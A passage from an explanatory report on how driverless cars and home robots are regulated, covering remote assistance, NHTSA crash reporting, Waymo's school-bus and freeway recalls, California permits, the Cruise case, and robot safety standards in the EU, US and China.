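The DMV therefore treats the two jobs differently. Remote drivers need a permit and a driving record similar to a test driver's. The DMV had proposed permits for remote assistants too, but dropped the idea because the car "retains continuous control" and because assistants change jobs often. Assistants still need training and a driving licence. The DMV told the Assembly's committee that a foreign licence is valid, so companies can employ remote staff abroad.

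Delay matters much more in teleoperation than in remote advice. If a robot's arm moves at half a metre per second and the operator's correction takes half a second to arrive, the arm travels 25 centimetres before the correction reaches it. Advice such as "put the gravy boat on the top rack" can arrive half a second late without much harm. California requires a company's safety case to describe the average and maximum delay between a car and its remote assistants, and how the company tested that its operations can cope with these delays.

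Waymo says its remote staff only advise. Even if all of the roughly 70 people available at any time had attended only to the 829 cars in the blackout area, each would have had about 12 cars. A headcount doesn't show how often the cars request help. California's new reports won't show it either, because they exclude questions that an assistant answers successfully.

### When a robot has hidden help

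Advice from a remote person is harder to distinguish from control in a robot than in a car. Someone watching a video of a robot arm loading a dishwasher usually can't tell whether a model or a remote operator is moving it. California's reporting rules cover vehicles on public roads, so they don't require similar reports from a company that demonstrates or sells a home robot.

A teleoperator's help can make a viewer greatly overestimate a robot's reliability. If a robot clears all ten dishes from 19 tables out of 20, it appears to succeed with about 99.5 per cent of dishes. A robot that succeeds with only 90 per cent on its own could produce the same result if a teleoperator rescued nearly all of its failures. Its real failure rate would be about 20 times what the viewer inferred.

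Hidden help also weakens an injury record. In the earlier calculation, 3 million hours without a serious injury supported a claim of fewer than one per million hours. If teleoperators had controlled the robots for 40 per cent of that time, only 1.8 million hours would be evidence about the model, and the claim would weaken to fewer than about 1.7 per million. Even this figure favours the model, because operators tend to take over at difficult moments, so the hours it handles alone are easier than average.

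Teleoperation can still be useful. A person who takes over when the robot is holding a knife may prevent an injury, and developers need recordings of people operating robots to train their models. A company could reasonably sell a service in which people do the hard parts, if it tells customers. Warehouse customers also have a commercial reason to ask how often people help, since a robot that needs an operator for every awkward parcel saves less labour than it seems to.

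### A report for the table-clearing robot

A useful report would cover all the work, not only the interventions. The table uses invented numbers to show what a company might publish for 100 robots that each clear two tables a day for 30 days. In it, a takeover means any occasion when a person stops the robot or starts directing its movements.

| Measure | One month |
|---|---|
| Work attempted | 6,000 tables in 1,500 hours |
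| Result | 4,800 finished without help, 600 with remote advice only, 480 after a takeover, 120 unfinished |
| Takeovers, by who started them | 380 by the robot asking, 70 by a remote operator, 50 by the owner |
| Takeovers, by cause | 210 unfamiliar object, 160 failing grip, 50 wrong plan, 40 person too close, 30 hardware or network fault, 10 precaution |
| Likely result without the takeover | 430 no harm, 62 damaged property, 7 minor injury, 1 serious injury |
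| Time under human control | 60 hours, or 4 per cent |
| Demonstrations recorded for training | 200 hours, counted separately |

From these figures, the company could truthfully advertise a robot that works autonomously 96 per cent of the time. It could also say that the robot finishes 80 per cent of tables without help. The second figure is more useful to a buyer, because a takeover may last only a few minutes but is often critical to finishing the job.

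The estimate of likely harm is the most valuable line and the hardest to produce. Nobody was hurt in this invented month, but without the operators the robot would have seriously injured about one person for every 6,000 tables it cleared. That would be a terrible record for an adult doing the same job. To make the estimate, the company could replay each takeover in simulation, as Waymo did with its test drivers' interventions. Simulators handle physical contact badly, so people would also have to review the recordings. The company could have three reviewers, including at least one from outside, judge each event separately, and publish how often they disagreed. Like California's testers, it should report every takeover, even if the simulation predicts no harm.

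This report could account for differences in difficulty by breaking down both the takeovers and the tables attempted in the same way, for instance by whether a small child was present and whether there was glassware on the table. California collected the road type for disengagements but not for miles driven. Homes vary in more ways than roads do, so comparisons would still be somewhat unfair.

Differences in judgement would matter less, because the robot's software can log every command from a person automatically, without anyone deciding whether safety "required" the takeover. People would still have to judge the cause and the likely harm. An owner who snatches a glass from the gripper leaves no command in the log, so the company would need to detect such events from the robot's force sensors or ask owners about them.

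The incentive to intervene less is harder to remove. If operators wait longer before taking over, the robot will probably break more dishes, so a reader should compare takeovers with breakages and injuries in the same month. A company could also cut takeovers by having the robot abandon difficult tasks, but then the robot would leave more tables unfinished. These comparisons work for common failures. If only one serious injury is expected each month, operators could be dangerously slow to take over for several months before the injury figures showed it. An outside auditor who sampled recordings of late takeovers might notice sooner.

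A takeover count fits a home robot's service better than a robotaxi's, as long as the remote operators are part of what the customer buys. The results would stop applying if the company later cut the number of operators per robot. In the example, each takeover lasts about 7 minutes. With 10,000 robots instead of 100, operators would spend about 200 hours a day in control. If half of that work came in the two hours after dinner, an average of 50 operators would be busy at once, and one bad software update could require many more. The report should therefore also state how long robots waited for help and what they were holding at the time.

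## Incident reports, recalls and permits for driverless cars

Both the federal government and the states regulate driverless-car companies in the United States. The federal regulator, NHTSA, collects crash reports nationwide and oversees recalls of faulty vehicles and software. The states decide whether and where the cars may drive, and California does this through permits.

### The federal crash-reporting order

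NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in 2021 and has amended it three times. The order applies only to the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). They include carmakers, robotaxi companies and suppliers of automated driving systems. They must report certain crashes on publicly accessible roads if the automation was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these deadlines for driverless cars.

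| What happened in the crash | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five calendar days after the company learns of it |
| None of these, but property damage probably exceeds $1,000 | The 15th of the following month |
| Less damage, but the driverless car was the only vehicle involved, or it struck another vehicle or object | The 15th of the following month |

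The five-day reporting period starts when the company receives an allegation from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit, even if nobody has verified it. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to withhold the software version, the written description of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. An outsider would need all three to check a safety case against a crash. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that the reports for Los Angeles County gave only general descriptions, with locations and other details redacted.

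On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. The child had minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and on 28 January filed the report that the order requires (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

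Waymo's comparison takes as given the car's speed when the child appeared, but a careful driver might already have been going more slowly. NHTSA opened a wider investigation that includes how the car is meant to behave near schools at drop-off time and whether it keeps to the speed limit.

### What the 2025 amendment removed

The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that it abolished both the one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes and a separate ten-day report. Companies also no longer have to update reports at fixed intervals when nothing has changed, file a report for a month without crashes, or duplicate another company's report. NHTSA estimates that the time spent on paperwork fell from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

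Some crashes no longer have to be reported at all. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of another vehicle hitting a driverless car and causing less than $1,000 of damage, with no injury or towing. NHTSA says such minor crashes seldom help it find defects. That is probably true, but the change makes raw crash counts from before and after June 2025 hard to compare. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Part of that fall may come from the narrower reporting rule.

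Several organisations asked NHTSA to collect more data, and it declined. It won't require reports of near misses, because of the extra work for companies, so a driverless car can do something plainly dangerous without its operator having to tell NHTSA, provided that the car doesn't hit anything or contribute to a crash. NHTSA also won't require reports of total mileage, because it designed the order to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. It can still ask for mileage during an investigation.

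### Investigations and software recalls

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which investigators send the company questions and a deadline. If the answers suggest a defect, investigators can open a deeper engineering analysis and press for a recall. The company is also legally required to tell NHTSA when it finds a safety defect, so most recalls are formally voluntary.

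Companies usually fix recalled driverless software with an update sent over the internet, so the cars rarely have to go to a garage. For each recall, the company files a report that describes the defect, how it came to light and the remedy. If NHTSA later doubts that the remedy worked, it can open a recall query.

A company can also restrict where and when its cars drive while it works on a fix. After a recall over flooded roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026. NHTSA (2026) recorded this as an interim remedy and told Waymo to file an amended report describing the permanent one. The interim limits were evidently not enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

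### The school-bus recall

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and drivers generally have to wait. Waymo's cars had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, when a car had correctly stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo gives this explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA.

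The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and down its left side while students were getting off. A local television station broadcast a video. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) lists that one media report as the evidence. The investigators reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened, since the cars were covering about two million miles a week.

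The school district in Austin, whose buses carry cameras, documented 19 violations in which Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses. In one, the car passed while a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

Waymo's engineers had found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company's Field Safety Committee approved an unscheduled update on 30 October, and every affected car received it between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December the Safety Board decided on a recall after reviewing data that included how often human drivers pass school buses. Waymo filed the recall report for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, more than three weeks after it finished installing the update.

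Austin officials said at least five violations came after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. By late January 2026 the total had reached 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta, Blad reports, and both districts had asked Waymo to stop offering rides while students were travelling to and from school.

One of the later cases had a different cause, a wrong answer from a remote worker. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading students and sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, adds that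 five other vehicles passed the bus.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the reported incidents had happened after the remedy date. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

### What would show that a fix worked

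Waymo says it validated the update before installing it. The update may well have removed the fault the engineers found, but that fault was only one cause of the dangerous behaviour, passing a stopped school bus. Changing how the software weighs its priorities could not have corrected the wrong answer from Michigan.

Waymo also had too little time to gather strong evidence from the road. It linked 12 citations to the fault between 25 September and 14 November 2025, or about one every four days. If citations arrived at random at that rate, about 13 days without one would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen. Showing that it had fallen by at least 90 per cent would take about 128 such days, and longer if schools were closed for part of the time. When Waymo filed its recall report, the whole fleet had been running the update for 23 days, including Thanksgiving.

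Tests before release could easily have missed the problem too. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If that meant 2,000 a week, 12 citations in about seven weeks would be about one for every 1,200 encounters. At that rate, a test of 500 ordinary encounters would have about a two-in-three chance of finding no violations. The true rate of violations was probably higher, because police don't issue a citation for every one.

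Waymo's record of about seven months without a citation is much better evidence, even allowing for the summer holidays. It suggests that Waymo's later changes helped, but not that the November 2025 update was sufficient. However, the record includes only violations that someone recorded and issued a citation for, and the earliest event in Waymo's own chronology led to no citation. NHTSA could learn more by asking Waymo for every logged encounter with a stopped school bus and how often the car drove past.

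The kitchen robot could develop a similar fault. It might correctly stop with a knife in its gripper when the child comes near, then start moving again to get out of the adult's way. The developer could make waiting for the child take priority over clearing the adult's way, and show that the robot now waits in every recorded case. Before declaring the problem fixed, the developer should say how many new encounters with a child it will examine, what would count as a failure, and how it has checked for other causes, such as remote staff misreading a camera image.

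### California's staged permits

A recall deals with a defect, while a permit controls the conditions in which a car may drive. In California, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to the DMV for commercial deployment. To carry passengers, it also needs approval from the state's utilities regulator. The DMV greatly enlarged Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, but Waymo still needed the utilities regulator's approval to start service in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

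California cities have little say over robotaxis. The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations* reported that the state's utilities regulator allowed Waymo onto freeways in parts of the state in 2024 and refused Los Angeles's request for hearings on disputed facts. San Diego's council has since asked the state for authority over when and how robotaxis operate in the city.

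The DMV's rules of April 2026 gave officials more ways to respond to bad driving. Police in San Bruno had once stopped a driverless car for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver. Police can now send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. Emergency officials can tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must direct the fleet to leave within two minutes. The DMV can also impose targeted restrictions on a company's operations (Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*). In October 2026, Moon reported a further rule with penalties for blockages of more than 30 minutes (*California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders*).

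### Taking freeways out of a permit

CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes incidents from months before the ban. Six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April and May 2026, and another seven entered closed lanes in the San Francisco area in May, according to the article. Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. It said a car might fail to recognise a construction zone, or might enter one because it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)). In the second case, as with the school buses, the car could recognise what was ahead and still prioritise wrongly.

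Waymo resumed freeway rides in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit on 11 November. The DMV judged the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering active construction zones even after Waymo had taken corrective action. Waymo says the November construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

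A regulator can remove one part of a permit when the permit describes the service as a set of separate conditions. The DMV removed driverless freeway operation from Waymo's permit but still allowed it on city streets, where the company's evidence and customers were mostly unaffected. This is an easier decision than suspending the whole service, because the regulator can address a specific danger without stranding everyone who depends on the taxis. Waymo also knows what it must prove to return to freeways, which is that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations there.

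However, the ban keeps Waymo off miles of freeway with no construction, while its cars can still meet road works on city streets. The DMV had good reasons to accept this mismatch. Mistakes at freeway speed are more dangerous, and a route planner can reliably leave out freeways, whereas the problem was that the cars didn't reliably avoid construction zones.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still developing a remedy. The other concerned police directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). The freeway ban was still in force after those filings,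 when SlashGear published *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026).

A permitted task set would allow the same kind of decision for the kitchen robot. If several robots mishandled knives, the developer could withdraw permission to handle knives but still allow plates and cups. A rule of "no sharp objects" would address the hazard more directly, but "only the blunt cutlery supplied with the robot" would be easier to check.

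### What happened to Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was once Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here it made her injuries worse.

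Cruise staff met state officials the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play officials the full video but had poor internet connections in several meetings, and that they had not pointed out the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports under the federal order.

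On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The utilities regulator suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports and paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

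A purely voluntary reporting system would reward concealment, because the company with the most to lose from a report usually holds the best evidence. Fines help to correct this incentive, but $2 million was a small sum for General Motors. Suspending Cruise's permits stopped its driverless service in California, which gave other companies a much stronger reason to be candid.

Officials also need a way to discover omissions. NHTSA rejected proposals for routine independent verification, partly because it would delay the reports. The agency checks police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported, and can demand more information during an investigation. This worked in the school bus cases because other people had filmed the incidents, but an omission would be much harder to discover if the company's own machine made the only recording.

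### Where the law requires a safety case

A regulator who has a company's safety case can ask which of its claims an incident has undermined. In the school bus incidents, that might be the claim that the cars obey traffic rules or that remote staff give reliable answers. Without a safety case, investigators have to reconstruct the company's safety argument by asking questions.

California's 2026 rules require a safety case, but US federal law doesn't require one for driverless cars in general. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA looks for defects afterwards. In May 2026 the agency was planning to turn its crash-reporting order into a permanent regulation, but that order requires crash reports, not a safety case.

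The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles require something close to a safety case. The manufacturer must document its safety concept, and the authorities audit both that concept and the company's safety management system. The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems, drafted for adoption in 2026, goes further by making a safety case central to approval. It also requires an audit and in-service monitoring. UN vehicle regulations of this kind bind only the countries that apply them, which do not include the United States.

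Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company seeking authorisation must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The Act leaves much of the detail about evidence to later regulations, so it is better described as a framework for safety cases than as a direct requirement for one. Withholding safety information or giving false safety information can be a crime under the Act, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

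### Which of these conditions hold in a home?

All these tools were easier to set up because robotaxis drive in public and belong to companies that regulators already know. The table compares these conditions with those of a robot in a private kitchen.

| Condition | Robotaxi | Robot in a private home |
|---|---|---|
| Registered machines | Every car has a licence plate and an identification number | Probably a serial number and an account with the maker |
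| Public places | Police, passers-by and cameras on buses can record what happened | Often only the family and the robot's own cameras |
| Identifiable incidents | Crashes are usually easy to identify | Some harm appears only later |
| One responsible company | Waymo develops the software and owns and runs the cars | The robot's maker, the model's developer, remote staff and the owner may each play a part |

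Registration would be the easiest condition to reproduce, because a maker could keep a list of every robot and the software it runs. Whether one company can take responsibility depends partly on whether it owns the robots. Waymo updated its whole fleet in 12 days because it owned every car. A company that leased out its robots could do much the same, but one that sold them might have to persuade owners to accept an update, or to stop using a robot until an update was available.

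The definition of an incident would need the most rewriting. The federal order requires a report when a driverless car hits an object and no other vehicle is involved, even if the damage is slight. Applied to kitchen robots, that rule would make every broken glass reportable. If 10,000 robots each broke one glass a month, their makers would file 10,000 reports a month, while NHTSA expects 9,574 a year from the whole car industry. A rule for home robots would have to focus on injuries, fires, poisonings and a short list of serious near misses, such as a blade moving close to a child.

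The lack of outside witnesses is the hardest problem. A television station and bus cameras exposed the school-bus violations, but a kitchen has no equivalent of either. The robot's own recordings could fill the gap, but they would also show the family's private life, so the owner would need to know what the company keeps and when it can pass recordings to an investigator. The federal order's broad definition of notice would suit robots well, since a complaint from an owner or a doctor could start the reporting period. But if parents treat a child's small burn themselves and tell no one, the maker may never learn that it had something to report.

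## Standards, law and responsibility for robots

California can demand a safety case from Waymo and bar its cars from a freeway. A company that finished a safety case for a kitchen robot would have no comparable regulator to send it to. No American agency checks the safety of household robots before they go on sale. In the European Union, an outside assessment body might examine some of the evidence. A warehouse customer or an insurer could ask for the safety case before doing business, but a family buying a robot probably wouldn't know such a document could exist.

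### What the standards cover

Safety standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but in practice companies often have little choice. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an American trade group, told a conference that companies have to comply once customers or regulators demand certification, according to ZDNet Korea.

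The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has two parts. Part 1 treats the robot as an "incomplete machine" (ISO, 2025), because an arm's hazards depend on its gripper, its task and the place where it works. Part 2 covers the finished application. Reichwein (2026) explains in *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer* that the 2025 revision dropped the term "collaborative robot" because whether a robot can safely work beside people depends on the whole application. An arm that is harmless while holding a sponge can be dangerous while holding a knife. This focus on the application resembles that of a safety case, which covers one use in one environment. But ISO 10218 doesn't apply where the public has access, so it excludes homes.

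ISO 13482, first published in 2014 for personal care robots, covers household robots. It would help the kitchen robot's developer with familiar hazards such as trapped fingers and batteries. It also lists wrong decisions by the robot as a hazard, but it gives much less help in showing that a learned model can tell bleach from water. Atharv Kolhar, a test engineer at the humanoid maker Figure, notes in a personal capacity that the standard predates modern foundation models (Kolhar (2026), in *We know how to build smarter robots*).

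Neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 deals with a humanoid that falls over when it loses power at an industrial site. BSI, the British standards body, explains in its notice proposing a new standard that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, while ISO 13482 leaves out industrial environments. In May 2025, ISO approved work on ISO 25785-1 to fill this gap. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish in about May 2028. Kolhar mistakenly gives May 2025 as the publication date, but ISO still lists the document as a committee draft.

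Even when finished, the standard won't cover the kitchen robot, because it applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. ISO refers makers of household robots to ISO 13482. The unfinished standard also excludes robots whose speed and direction a human operator controls entirely, and hazards from dangerous loads such as acids. A separate Part 2 will deal with integrating the robot into an application. For several years, then, the developer of a two-legged home robot will have a standard that covers home use but only an unfinished one that covers balancing.

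UL 4600 can supply the structure for a robot's safety case, and Semiconductor Engineering lists it among emerging frameworks for robots. It is attractive partly because it allows a developer to argue for the safety of machine learning. Some current standards explicitly exclude AI from functions where a failure would be most serious, according to Andrew Johnston of the chip designer Imagination Technologies in the same article. The developer would have to replace the standard's driving prompts with ones about blades, chemicals and children. A buyer could learn from a developer's claim to have followed UL 4600 how the safety argument was organised, but not whether the robot had passed a recognised test for kitchens.

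### European rules and their new dates

The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The manufacturer has to assess the risks of the finished machine, including foreseeable misuse, and keep a technical file that authorities can inspect. This file is the closest European equivalent to a robot safety case, although it need not contain an explicit argument connecting each piece of evidence to a claim.

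Harmonised standards usually make compliance easier to show, because a manufacturer that follows them can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that until such standards exist for the new regulation, manufacturers must still assess the risks using current technical standards, and should consider the state of science and technology to limit their liability.

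The regulation also requires an outside body to assess some machines that use machine learning for safety functions, if their behaviour is "self-evolving". IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* treats the handling of such systems as central to the new arrangement. A robot that kept learning in customers' homes would seem to qualify if its safety functions depended on what it learned. It is less clear whether the term covers a model that stops learning before it goes on sale.

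The AI Act would have added its own requirements for high-risk AI. The Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, exempted machinery from the AI Act's direct technical requirements, so manufacturers shouldn't need a separate assessment (EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*). The European Commission can instead add requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) notes that these requirements must reflect the AI Act's main obligations.

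Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the rules for high-risk AI systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. Machinery is no longer in that group of products, so the AI Act sets no separate deadline for a typical factory robot. A warehouse robot that also rated workers' performance could still come under the rules that apply from December 2027.

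A home robot is harder to classify. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that EU electrical or radio rules already cover. If a table-clearing robot with a wireless connection counted as an appliance, the August 2028 date might apply to it after all. The developer would need a legal opinion to know which technical file to prepare.

The industry group DIGITALEUROPE, in *AI omnibus* (2026), welcomed the change, estimating that it would save a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in duplicated first-year costs. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that the change means rules written specifically for AI no longer apply directly to safety-critical AI. A single assessment could be as demanding as two, but only if the Commission adds strong requirements to the machinery law, and until it does, there is good reason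 to worry about workers' safety.

### Reporting injuries in the United States

American law treats workplaces and homes separately. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots, but employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. Employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, and a work-related amputation, loss of an eye or in-patient hospitalisation within 24 hours. Many employers must also keep a log of less serious injuries.

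The duty to report workplace injuries to OSHA falls on the employer. If a robot crushed a worker's hand in a warehouse, the warehouse might have to report the injury, but the robot's maker and the model's developer would not. Ten warehouses could each report one injury involving the same model without any of them noticing the pattern.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees products used in homes. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report to it within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard, or that the product poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. They can usually take up to ten working days to investigate first.

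A robot maker has more discretion over what to report than a driverless-car company, which must report even an unverified allegation of a serious crash. A robot maker that learned of a child's minor cut could decide that it was an isolated accident and report nothing. Neither OSHA nor the consumer agency routinely collects the number of hours robots work, so outsiders couldn't calculate an injury rate from the reports.

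### China's plan for standards

China has the most detailed plan for humanoids, though most of it is not yet binding. On 28 February 2026, a committee under the industry ministry released a national standards system that more than 120 organisations helped develop. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) lists its six parts: common foundations, computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics.

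The system organises standards that others still have to write. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree and a vice-chair of the committee, named shared definitions of tasks, evaluation systems and safety standards as immediate priorities, according to ECNS's *Humanoid robotics making big strides* (2026). Shared task definitions would help with the kitchen robot. One company could now count a table as cleared when the plates reach the dishwasher, while another could also require an unbroken wine glass and a clean surface.

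In August, the ministry proposed formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including methods for grading robots' capabilities and rules for giving each robot a unique identifier (Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026)). By October, China's market regulator had approved six national standards for humanoids, including one on how they perceive their surroundings (Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026)). The "GB/T" in that standard's code marks it as recommended, so companies don't have to follow it.

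The ministry went further on 2 December and announced plans for nine mandatory standards. The proposed ethics standard would define the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers. Global Times reports that robots would have to identify themselves as robots whenever they were on, and get explicit confirmation before any intimate physical contact. They would not be allowed to encourage users to become emotionally dependent.

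Other standards in the package matter more for a robot that clears a table. They cover electrical and mechanical safety, logging systems and the protection of sensitive data, according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026). Good logs would help investigators find out why a robot had moved a knife towards a child. The ethics standard would require companies to delete data within set periods, so the drafters will have to decide how long companies can keep recordings that might explain an injury that appears later.

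These rules are years away. N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* explains that the ministry was asking for comments on whether to start drafting, and that each project has 18 months. If work began in December 2026, the drafts would be due in about June 2028. Unitree, UBTECH and AgiBot, which all make humanoids, are among the main drafters of the ethics standard. They know what is technically feasible, but they also have an interest in requirements that their own robots already meet.

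In separate guidelines issued on 30 November, China's science ministry called on developers to include ways for a person to suspend, adjust or end a robot's operation (Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026)). The guidelines are not a mandatory product standard.

### What robot developers publish about safety

In the meantime, developers mostly decide for themselves what to publish. The table lists a prominent public example from each of six developers, along with the part of Waymo's approach it most resembles.

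| Developer | Public safety material | Closest part of Waymo's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Tests of how models judge danger, restrictions on use and limited early access | Testing, operational design domain and staged release |
| Figure | A 2025 statement by its safety head about battery testing | Control of architectural hazards |
| 1X | A policy, described at the 2025 launch of its NEO home robot, of not handling hot, heavy or sharp objects | Operational design domain |
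| Agility | Emergency-stop functions announced in 2025 for its Digit warehouse robot | Minimal risk condition |
| Boston Dynamics | A 2022 pledge with five other organisations not to weaponise general-purpose robots | Control of misuse |
| Tesla | Elon Musk's 2022 description of a spoken stop command that no remote update could change | Minimal risk condition |

These examples differ greatly in strength. Google DeepMind has published test methods and results that other researchers can examine, while Musk described a feature he intended to build. 1X's policy comes closest to a permitted task set, and under it the kitchen robot would not handle the sharp knife or the hot casserole dish.

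None of the six developers appears to have published an outline of a full safety case, a rate of injuries per hour worked, or an equivalent of Waymo's twelve readiness criteria. Tesla must report crashes involving its driverless cars to NHTSA, but no similar order covers its humanoid. Kolhar notes that anyone can buy a humanoid for $14,000 that is not backed by a reviewed safety certification or a standard test.

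Google DeepMind can't fill in all of Waymo's criteria, because it supplies models for robots that other companies build and run. It tells developers in its guidance that they are responsible for keeping the robot's surroundings safe, according to Reichwein, whose own company has a commercial interest in robot safety. The warning is reasonable, but the robot maker needs enough information about the model to act on it.

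### The lawsuit against Figure

A lawsuit against Figure is about how much influence a safety engineer has inside a robot company. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claims that Figure dismissed several of his proposals because it wanted to reach the market quickly, and that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

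Gruendel says he warned Figure's chief executive and chief engineer that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also says that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel had prepared a safety roadmap to present to two prospective investors. Gruendel alleges that Figure "gutted" the plan in the same month it closed a large investment round.

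Figure replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would disprove his "falsehoods" in court. The allegations remain unproven. Five months before he sued, Gruendel publicly praised Figure's "safety-forward approach" and said he believed the company had designed the safest lithium-ion battery on the humanoid market (Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*). He may have been happy with the battery and worried about the arms, or he may have felt obliged to sound positive. Either way, outsiders can learn little about a robot's safety from an employee's public praise.

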